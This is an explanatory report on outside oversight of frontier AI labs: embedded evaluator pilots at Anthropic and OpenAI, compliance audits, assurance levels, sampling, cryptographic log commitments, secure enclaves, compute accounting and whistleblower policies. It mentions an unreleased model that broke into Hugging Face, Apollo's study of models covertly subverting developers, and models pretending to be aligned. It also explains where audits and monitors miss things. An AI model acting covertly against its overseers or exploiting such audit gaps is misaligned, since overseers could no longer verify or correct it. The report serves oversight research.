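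SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of the previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Because SecureBio is in the lowest tier, Anthropic can block a critical review of one of the risks that worry people most. Anthropic has good reason to check such a review for dangerous details before publication, but a right to remove those details would be enough. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

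Anthropic is also working on an agreement with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture. The agreement would cover model evaluations, adversarial testing and assessments of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic is in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI promised them "deep access" to some of the resources its own researchers use, such as source code, training data and monitoring systems. Each organisation's access depends on its task.

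Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers' intentions. They will assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert their developers' aims.
2. Strong tests and red-teaming do not bring out such behaviour.
3. The models have not attempted it during internal use.
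4. OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim is the most valuable for an outsider to check, because nobody can test it on a released model. But OpenAI limits Apollo to agreed models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can also withhold material that is technically infeasible to provide, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, though it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

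OpenAI's rules on interviews are much tighter than Anthropic's. OpenAI chooses which employees may speak to Apollo, though Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for a week. If Apollo finds the gap in the logs, it can publish the finding, subject to redactions. If it can't find the gap, it has to ask OpenAI for a formal statement. OpenAI may refuse, and Apollo may then report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This sensibly guards against publishing rumours. But an engineer who isn't on the approved list can't raise the matter in confidence, because OpenAI would hear about the approach first.

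METR has a narrower task at OpenAI. It will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR can choose what to investigate within that run, test versions of the model saved during training, and read transcripts and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The two organisations have provisionally agreed to a second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring but have not settled its scope.

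Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing the alignment tests that OpenAI runs late in a model's development. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can see a handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's employees use, and can read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access, and Transluce will publish a list of its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

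Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased at the time, so under these terms Transluce could not have told the public if it had found a similar danger before the attack. It could have told OpenAI's board, whose Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. After the pilot, OpenAI and Transluce intend to work together for about eight weeks in early 2027, including on how test results affect decisions to release a model.

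Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Its staff will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. The work may make the models safer but would give the public little independent evidence about how OpenAI runs its safety programme.

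### How the terms compare

The subjects and the access differ even between evaluators at the same company.

| Evaluator and lab | Length | Subject | What the evaluator sees | Lab's own commitments in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Since October 2026 | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's risk assessors | Yes, as part of its safety practices |
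| SecureBio at Anthropic | One review at present | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report | Less than METR | No |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Agreement still in preparation | Evaluations, adversarial testing and model behaviour | Less than METR | Not among the announced tasks |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four months | Covert action by models against their developers | Selected models, code, training data, test results and monitoring records | No |
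| METR at OpenAI | Short pilot | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks | The quality and coverage of alignment tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts and safety case documents | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Short pilot | Debugging and alignment during training | The internal workings of models | No |

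Three of the arrangements have fairly detailed public terms on staff, money and publication.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with a colleague | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo must tell OpenAI if others approach it | Researchers who can explain the tests |
| Internal messages | Not among the announced exclusions | No access to Slack, the company's messaging system | No access to Slack |
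| Funding | METR takes no payment | OpenAI's general policy is to offer its assessors payment | Transluce takes no payment; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What the lab can redact | Information in narrow categories that it defined in advance | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Disclosing the limits | METR may say whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Apollo may explain how redactions and refused confirmations affect its conclusions | Transluce may say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

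All three evaluators can at least warn readers about missing evidence, which the researchers at OpenAI in July and August could not do.

### Measured against the pledges

Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. METR has tools similar to an employee's, staff can talk to it fairly freely, and it can examine the company's practices. In principle, it could check whether the biological filters now run on every platform, or whether at least 200 employees received the last full risk report. Its access excludes architecture, which is a real limit, but many companies also keep some secrets from their own employees. The access will prove continuous only if METR still has it after publishing something Anthropic dislikes.

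OpenAI's pilots fall well short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. The two pilots with announced lengths last six weeks and four months. Mowshowitz points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read internal Slack messages.

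Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed were among the strongest critics of the pilots, which they thought weakened Altman's September promise of "continued, employee-like access". One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during his last week at the company. He asked colleagues why these negotiations were happening when Altman had already promised that access, and he said nobody had a good answer.

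OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and request formal statements about things they learn informally. In its announcement, OpenAI linked the pilots to the White House Accord, which requires only an external auditor or evaluator. Mowshowitz notes that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

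The lack of standards explains why OpenAI might start with a small project, but not why an evaluator should need approval to hear from an employee, given that Anthropic had announced freer terms a month earlier. Altman's promise had no deadline, so OpenAI could still keep it by giving a later group of evaluators longer and broader access, which it had not done by December 2026.

Google, Meta and xAI have also promised an external auditor or evaluator by signing the Accord, but they could keep that promise without giving anyone the access an employee has. Google and Meta have let outsiders examine internal models before, in METR's pilot assessment at four companies in early 2026. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, supported Amodei's proposal in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, but his support does not commit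 xAI to admitting evaluators.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 5 November, METR published two documents based on deep access to Anthropic. One estimated how fast the company's AI research was accelerating and how much of the acceleration was due to AI. The other reviewed the chapter on automated research in the August risk report.

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the score rose before and after October 2025.

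The recent rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After considering all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate.

METR was confident that the extra speed didn't come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI, mainly as an assistant to human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that, in informal polls, users of Anthropic's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was double what staff had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered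 this very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and individual speedups don't necessarily speed up the whole company as much.

METR's estimate of 1.9 was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had already published in the system card for its Haiku 5.5 model because METR included unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still claim that the underlying rate of progress had not changed, apart from one jump. He thinks that claim no longer holds once the internal models are included.

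The exact size of the acceleration is uncertain. The index favours tasks with answers that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate progress in messier work. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look fast. But further automation could make the estimate too low. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR's team had some disagreements about the evidence.

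In the second document, which rated the risk low but questioned whether the models were still below the early-warning threshold, METR compared the public risk report with the private version and other internal data. METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

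In a comment quoted by Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR said that, from her reading of METR's report and Anthropic's policy, Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The policy sets that threshold at a doubling, which is right at METR's best estimate, but METR's range extends well to either side, so the data alone can't show whether the threshold was met. Anthropic treated it as met in its November filing to investors.

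Anthropic's heavy redactions make much of this hard to check. The company had the right to remove any non-public information from the assessment of its research speed, but under the October terms for embedded evaluators it can redact only information in the agreed categories. In the statement that ETV Bharat published, Sam McCandlish says the assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it, and that METR had complete independence to reach its own conclusions.

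The November documents therefore show how useful internal access can be, but they don't test the new publication terms. A good test would be whether METR could publish the same evidence under those terms. If the agreed categories include details of training and computing power, METR might again have to leave out much the same material.

### Who chooses the evaluators, and who pays them

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this threatens the evaluators' independence, and Anthropic has recognised the problem. In June 2026, it proposed rules that would require large developers to hire an independent evaluator with no financial ties to them. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that the proposal included a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies, to prevent companies from looking for the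 most lenient evaluator, a practice called "evaluator shopping".

No such system exists, so Anthropic applies its own conditions for now. It wants evaluators with the expertise to notice when a test has failed, for example because a model is only pretending to be aligned. It also says evaluators should have enough access, be free to publish, own no shares in the company and not depend on it for money or operations.

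METR meets the financial condition better than most because it takes no fees from the labs. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reports that it also refuses money from their employees. According to METR's *Featured Research*, it uses the labs' models for free in its research and engineering as well as its evaluations. Losing that access would therefore be inconvenient.

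METR's social ties are harder to assess. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some of its donors have links to effective altruism, a movement that has long funded work on AI risk. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has criticised METR's connections with people and investors close to Anthropic.

Some overlap between evaluators and labs is hard to avoid, because people who have trained large models are more likely to know which records to ask for, and most of them have worked at a large lab. These ties didn't stop METR from saying that Anthropic's public report had understated the acceleration. But they might affect which questions evaluators think are worth asking, and criticising one report doesn't rule that out. Choosing evaluators with different backgrounds would help more than asking METR's staff to prove they are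 impartial.

Some other evaluators have more obvious commercial ties. Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to develop new safeguards, according to Tom's Hardware. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, could therefore test models that its parent company had helped to protect. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. The refusal suggests some independence, though OpenAI remains both a partner and a possible buyer.

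Evaluators have tried to deal with such problems by publishing rules. SecureBio set out principles for staying independent of the developers it assesses (mattsbiodefense, 2026, *Five Things*). Transluce will report its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. However, each Transluce employee who takes part needs OpenAI's approval. OpenAI can screen them for conflicts of interest, which is reasonable, but also for security and confidentiality, which it could use as grounds to exclude a particular critic.

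Tom's Hardware reports that some critics see the same conflict of interest as in accounting, where companies hire their own auditors, and think only state regulation will solve it.

### Six people, and a lab that can ask them to leave

The most practical objection is that there are too few evaluators. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects a team with employee-level access to spend most of its time keeping up with the volume of documents an employee receives. In his experience, two auditors in a large organisation find real problems in the areas they reach and learn little about the rest.

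Krell works in an industry that sells security testing, but his point is sound. Six people can find a serious failure, and one such finding could justify the whole arrangement, but they can't assure the public that there are no others. The shortage also leads labs to use the same organisations. METR has the deepest access at Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four evaluators, so any blind spot it has could affect what the public learns about both companies.

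Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, though it admits the parallel isn't perfect. Krell thinks the comparison works against the company, because bank examiners have larger teams, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. They also answer to a regulator, and a bank that dislikes their findings can't remove them, whereas METR works at Anthropic by agreement with the company.

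A lab could avoid criticism by letting an evaluator's pilot end and inviting someone else to do the next one. METR has acknowledged that its need for good relations affected what it included in its report on four labs. The right to publicise refused requests gives evaluators some protection, because a lab that shut one out after a critical report would have to explain why. But that protection is weakest for short pilots like OpenAI's, which end on schedule whatever the evaluators find.

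## How would an audit or a technical proof of compliance work?

A compliance review checks the promises in a lab's own safety framework one at a time, whereas an embedded evaluator can follow up whatever looks suspicious. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outside reviewer could carry out a compliance review. They distinguish this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is strong enough to control the danger. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, had promised to commission compliance reviews.

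No existing kind of firm is well suited to the job. The "Big Four" accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) have long experience reviewing compliance and keeping clients' secrets, but they know little about frontier AI. Evaluators such as METR understand the models but had never done a compliance review when the paper came out. Homewood and colleagues therefore suggest that a lab with enough money hire an accounting firm, which would bring in technical specialists.

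The evidence can be sorted into four tiers. Structural sources, such as organisation charts and board minutes, show how a company intends to govern itself. Procedural sources include written procedures and approval emails. For operational evidence, the reviewer interviews staff and watches them work. Technical evidence comes from logs, test results and direct tests of the models. The deeper tiers give more assurance but expose more confidential information. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that outside firms caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020.

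The reviewer also has to decide how to judge compliance. Checking against the framework's own wording takes little work, but vague promises leave much to the reviewer's judgement. The reviewer can instead translate each promise into "controls", specific measures that the company either has or lacks. In the paper's example, a promise to keep a safety case accurate after release becomes five controls, including two named staff who monitor it and a quarterly review of the threats.

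| Question | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews? | Big Four firm | Big Four firm and an AI evaluator | Big Four firm and specialists in several fields |
| What evidence? | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four tiers |
| How do they judge? | By the framework's own wording | By a short list of controls | By a detailed list of controls |
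| What does the company disclose? | That a review took place | The overall result to the public; a summary to customers, industry bodies and governments | A summary to the public; fuller results to the others |
| What if the lab fails? | Nothing has to wait | Some development or release waits until a few key areas comply | The same, for more areas |
| When? | Whenever the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

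Homewood and colleagues think leading labs could manage either of the first two versions for their first review. The minimalist version would tell the public almost nothing. An accounting firm could read the board minutes and find no fault with them, and the company could then announce that it had been independently reviewed.

### One promise under review

Anthropic's current policy requires it to keep its filters against dangerous biological requests at least as robust as its first ones. Suppose a reviewer had checked a promise like this in March 2026, when the filters had been off on the contractors' platforms for about ten months.

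The reviewer would first have to settle where the promise applies. If it covers every platform on which people can use the model, the company and the reviewer might agree on these five controls, which are invented for this example:

1. The company keeps a complete list of those platforms.
2. A named person is responsible for the filters.
3. Staff must confirm that the filters are on before a platform opens.
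4. Any exemption needs written approval.
5. Every day, an automatic test request on each platform confirms that the filters respond.

A reviewer could confirm the second control from an organisation chart and the third from a launch checklist, but both documents could look fine while a setting kept the filters off. Engineers might have mentioned the setting in an interview, but only if they knew about it. The reviewer's surest method would have been to send a test request through a contractor platform and see it reach the model unfiltered. The filters' own log would not have helped, because the same setting had turned off the log too.

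Homewood and colleagues describe a method in which the reviewer tests a random sample of the controls for each objective. A reviewer who picked two of these five would have only a 40% chance of testing the fifth. It would be better to test the controls closest to the danger every time and sample the rest.

Whether a review catches a problem also depends on when it happens. The gap lasted from May 2025 to April 2026, so a reviewer who came every April could have missed it until it was closing. Homewood and colleagues also discuss reviews triggered by events. A review triggered by Anthropic's introduction of stronger protections in May 2025 might have found the gap within weeks.

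### Four levels of assurance

A reader of an audit report needs to know how thoroughly the auditor investigated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The audits it describes are broader than a compliance review, because the auditor also compares the company's practices with regulations and industry best practice.

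| Level | Length | Main access | What the auditor could detect | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with and without filters; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed models; any deliberate concealment |
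| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs; records of computing use; full safety cases; interviews across several teams | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; broken procedures in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internal workings; authority to examine any system or decision | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
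| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and surprise inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues rated the best existing practice in January 2026 as AAL-1. They recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They expected AAL-2 to be feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two higher levels might become feasible in 2027 if investment began soon.

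Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, about $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at higher levels. These sums are small for the largest labs, but skilled people are harder to find. The same researchers estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on evaluating the safety of frontier AI.

METR's months of work at Anthropic in the second half of 2026 had several features of AAL-2, but its published assessments dealt with particular questions. A full AAL-2 audit would look at the company's practices more widely and confirm that the models it examined were the ones in use.

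That breadth matters because findings about one product may not hold for the whole company. Its best-known model may be well protected while staff or contractors use a riskier version. The company can also change a filter after the audit. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions its conclusion depends on, and the conclusion to lapse when those conditions change.

### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor?

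Financial auditors also examine confidential records so that outsiders can rely on a company's public claims. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a financial statement, which the company writes and someone else verifies. They also draw warnings from finance, including the case of Enron, an energy company that paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $27 million for consulting and $25 million for auditing. As a result, Andersen had a lot to lose by displeasing its client and sometimes audited work it had helped design.

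After Enron collapsed, the United States created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the auditors of publicly traded companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI. It would set standards, repeat some audits to check their results, and revoke the accreditation of auditors who did poor work. The White House Accord has no such body, and the companies choose their own auditors.

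Auditors still have an incentive to please their clients even when an inspector checks their work, and the board's inspections of financial auditors have repeatedly found them following checklists mechanically. Brundage and colleagues would require someone other than the audited company to pay for an audit at AAL-3. Insurers could pay, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk, or the money could come from a fund run by a regulator or a levy on the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues don't choose between these options, since there is little evidence about how well they work.

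Miles Brundage, the lead author, has since mentioned a simpler rule, that "auditees can pay but not select", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. He runs AVERI, an AI auditing research institute that takes no cash from frontier labs, though it accepts free use of some of their models. Letting labs pay their auditors but not choose them seems the most practical first step, because it would weaken labs' influence over auditors without requiring a new source of funding.

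Even good financial auditors promise only "reasonable assurance", and they have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud. An AI audit will probably not guarantee that a lab is honest either.

### What a sample can prove

No auditor can read every record at a large lab, but they can learn a lot from a random sample. Suppose 1% of records break a rule. Each record the auditor draws has a 99% chance of being clean, so the chance that all *n* are clean is 0.99^*n*, and the chance of finding at least one violation is 1 − 0.99^*n*. That is 63% for 100 records and about 95% for 300. The size of the full set makes almost no difference as long as it is much larger than the sample, so a sample of 300 is about as informative for 30 million records as for 30,000.

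Rare violations are much harder to find.

| Share of records that break the rule | Chance that 300 random records reveal one | Records needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | About 300 |
| 0.1% | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 3% | About 30,000 |

An auditor who finds no violations in 300 records can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% break the rule, but can't conclude that none do. That would be enough for checking whether staff usually complete a form, but it is far from enough for biological weapons, where one conversation in a million could matter.

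Random sampling can miss rare problems. Anthropic had a model search all of the roughly 133 million exchanges on its contractor platforms, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk, or about one in 111,000 if each exchange counts as one record. A random sample of 300 would have had about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. An auditor would have needed to sample about 330,000 for a 95% chance, so it was sensible to have a model search everything.

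The formula also works only if the auditor recognises every violation. If the auditor misses half of them, a 1% violation rate looks like 0.5%, and the chance of finding any in 300 records falls from 95% to 78%.

### Records the auditor never sees

This arithmetic fails if the lab chooses which records the auditor can sample from. If the lab removes the bad 1% beforehand, the auditor will find nothing wrong, whether they draw 300 of the remaining records or read them all.

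A cryptographic commitment solves part of this problem. The lab uses a mathematical function to turn each record into a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, then combines all the fingerprints into a single one that it publishes. Changing even one letter in any record changes the published fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different set of records that matches it. If the lab also mixes random data into each record, nobody can learn anything about the contents from the fingerprint.

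A published fingerprint of a lab's safety logs can show that the logs have not changed since a certain date, but not that they were complete on that date. Suppose a lab publishes a fingerprint on 1 March, then finds an embarrassing entry in May and deletes it. An auditor who arrives in June can tell that the logs no longer match. But if the lab left the entry out before 1 March, or if the system never recorded the event, as happened with Anthropic's filters, the incomplete logs will still match.

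To detect omissions, an auditor needs evidence that the lab doesn't control. The UK's AISI, for example, held its own transcripts of the July 2026 cyber tests. For the filters, invoices from the vendors that vetted the contractors could have led an auditor to the platforms even if Anthropic's list had left them out. Brundage and colleagues also suggest comparing public documents with private ones and giving employees a protected way to report what is missing. They think an auditor should count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors can.

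### Proving which model gave an answer

During the dispute over Deep Think, outsiders couldn't tell which model Google's product was running. In principle, Google could have proved which one by publishing a fingerprint of each model version, then attaching to an answer a zero-knowledge proof that the model with a particular fingerprint produced it. Such a proof shows that a statement is true without disclosing the private data behind it, in this case the model itself. Anyone could have checked the proof without an auditor.

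The obstacle is the amount of computation this kind of proof requires. Brundage and colleagues describe current work on proofs of narrower properties, such as privacy and fairness, and say the methods need to become much more efficient before they are practical at scale. This kind of proof is still a proposal for a frontier lab's everyday products.

Secure hardware may be a quicker route. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, that keeps the data inside it private and can issue a signed statement of which code it is running. *Attestable Audits*, by Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, describes a prototype that runs safety tests in an enclave and lets users verify that they are using a compliant model. Users don't have to trust the lab, but they do have to trust the hardware, so the guarantee is weaker than a mathematical proof.

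A cheaper method is to query a model regularly and look for statistical changes in its answers. This needs no help from the lab and can suggest that the lab has replaced a model without saying so. But researchers don't yet know how reliable the method is, and have done little to test whether it would detect a change to a filter or to a model's standing instructions.

### Testing a model without seeing it

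An evaluator who tests a model through the company's own service normally has to send the company the test questions. The company could then use them to prepare its next model, which would spoil the test. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but the company is very unlikely to hand over the model, which is its most valuable asset.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first "double-blind" evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model, in which Google could not see the questions and the evaluators could not see the model's weights. OpenMined, which supplied the software, describes two tests in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI ran the first with unreleased questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran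 the second with its own questions.

The model and the questions both went into an enclave in encrypted form. Each side had to approve the code before anything ran. Neither wanted to show the other all of its code, so the software restricted the hidden parts to a list of permitted operations, none of which could send data over the network. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. It then gave Google a confidential report.

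If everything works as designed, this proves that the approved code ran on the model in the enclave and that neither side saw the other's secrets. To show that customers get the same model, the lab would also have to prove that the weights in the enclave match those in its product. Even with a secure test, how much the results reveal about the model depends on the questions in it.

The extra computation is under 5%, according to measurements by Nvidia, which makes the chips. MINT Research reports that most of the cost came from drawing up legal agreements and reviewing code. It also describes two important shortcomings. Some of Google's code was too complicated to inspect or restrict fully, and AVERI accepted this. Google's own services also signed and verified the enclave's statement about what it was running, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent.

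The pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model that was a year old and fitted on one chip. The pilot was still a big advance on a 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK's institute, because that demonstration used the long-obsolete GPT-2 and five rows of sample data. The next step is to make the method work across many chips, as the largest models require. The partners published no results, so the public learned that the method works but not how Gemini scored.

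EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, and OpenMined demonstrated a related technique that lets an outside evaluator query a private dataset without direct access to it. An auditor might use this to check a lab's claim that it had removed dangerous biology papers from its training data, provided the dataset queried was the one the lab trained on.

### Accounting for computing power

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a large project is hard to hide from someone who can count the chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how such checks could work. It deals mainly with treaties between countries, but many of the same methods could apply to companies.

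A data centre would keep a register of what its chips had done. A verifier would confirm parts of it, for example by rerunning some of the declared jobs and comparing the results. The data centre would then try to show that the remaining chip time was too little for a forbidden training run.

In an invented example, a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. The verifier confirms what the chips did for 6.9 million chip-hours, leaving 300,000 unexplained. If a forbidden run needs 1 million chip-hours, it can't have taken place there that month. But four such months would leave 1.2 million unexplained, which is enough for the run. A company could also spread a run over several data centres, so the verifier has to know about all of them.

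Rerunning jobs is difficult because it needs a data centre that both sides trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Another option is to put a secure processor next to each AI chip, in a case that destroys the chip if anyone tampers with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated that one version could be ready in less than two years and fitted to existing chips. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues still listed such devices among technologies that need more research. Most of the methods Scher and Thiergart describe would take years to develop, although they think physical inspections could often serve the same purpose sooner.

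An auditor at AAL-2 could start without any of this, because a lab's ordinary records already show roughly which teams used its chips. Those records could show, for example, how much computing power OpenAI's Superalignment team received.

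## What can employees reveal, and what protects them?

Employees are often the only witnesses to whether a lab followed an internal rule, because they are there when colleagues apply it or ignore it. The public learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team was short of computing power because people who knew the team's work told a journalist. No lab record ever showed the public this.

If a lab promises to test every model for help with biological weapons before release, only someone inside could report that staff ran the test five times and published the lowest result, or that a manager cut it short to meet a launch date. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) lists other breaches that insiders might see, such as designing a test so that it predictably understates what a model can do, misrepresenting results to a regulator, or releasing a system despite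 results that flagged a substantial risk. An auditor could find some of this in the logs, but an employee can tell the auditor which logs to check and recall instructions that nobody wrote down.

### Leaving agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, if they wanted to keep equity they had already earned, The Information reports. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting nearly $2 million at risk. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down because of press coverage, and that the law offered him little protection. OpenAI has since removed the policy, but while it was in force, outsiders could not take a former employee's silence as a sign that all was well.

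In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help much, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them were not yet illegal. The letter asked AI companies to agree to four things:

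1. They would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by withholding money they had earned.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protected trade secrets.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

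A company can meet the first request by deleting a clause from its contracts. The fourth is much harder to accept because it would let an employee decide that the company's own process had failed and then publish the company's secrets.

### What the labs' own policies offer

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* graded the labs' policies in November 2025. The table gives each company's scores on three of the criteria and its overall average, all out of 10.

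| Company | Range of people covered | Information about reporting outside the company | Ease of access for the people covered | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 10 | 10 | 2 | 4.9 |
| OpenAI | 3 | 10 | 10 | 4.8 |
| Anthropic | 10 | 10 | 0 | 4.7 |
| Meta | 2 | 5 | 8 | 2.2 |
| xAI | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1.0 |

To do well on coverage, a policy should include former employees, contractors, suppliers and anyone who helps a colleague to report, as well as current staff. OpenAI's policy was easy to find but covered few of these groups and left out contractors. Anthropic's covered them all, though some of the details come from the company's survey answers. It had no public version, so a contractor who noticed a problem there might have struggled to find the policy.

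Both companies have published more since then. In January, OpenAI (2026) released a revised Raising Concerns Policy that covers AI safety, the law and company policies, so an employee can use it to report a breach of OpenAI's safety framework even if no law applies. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), Anthropic had already identified three internal channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality to guard against retaliation. Anthropic has also published a policy on reporting failures to follow its Responsible Scaling Policy.

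The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a Berlin group that supports people who report problems at AI companies, still considers OpenAI's published whistleblowing policy the most comprehensive. AIWI says it evaluated the 2024 version and discloses its contact with OpenAI. It lists xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as not having published their policies. When AIWI asked companies to publish their policies in 2025, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter, according to The Information, which does not name the company.

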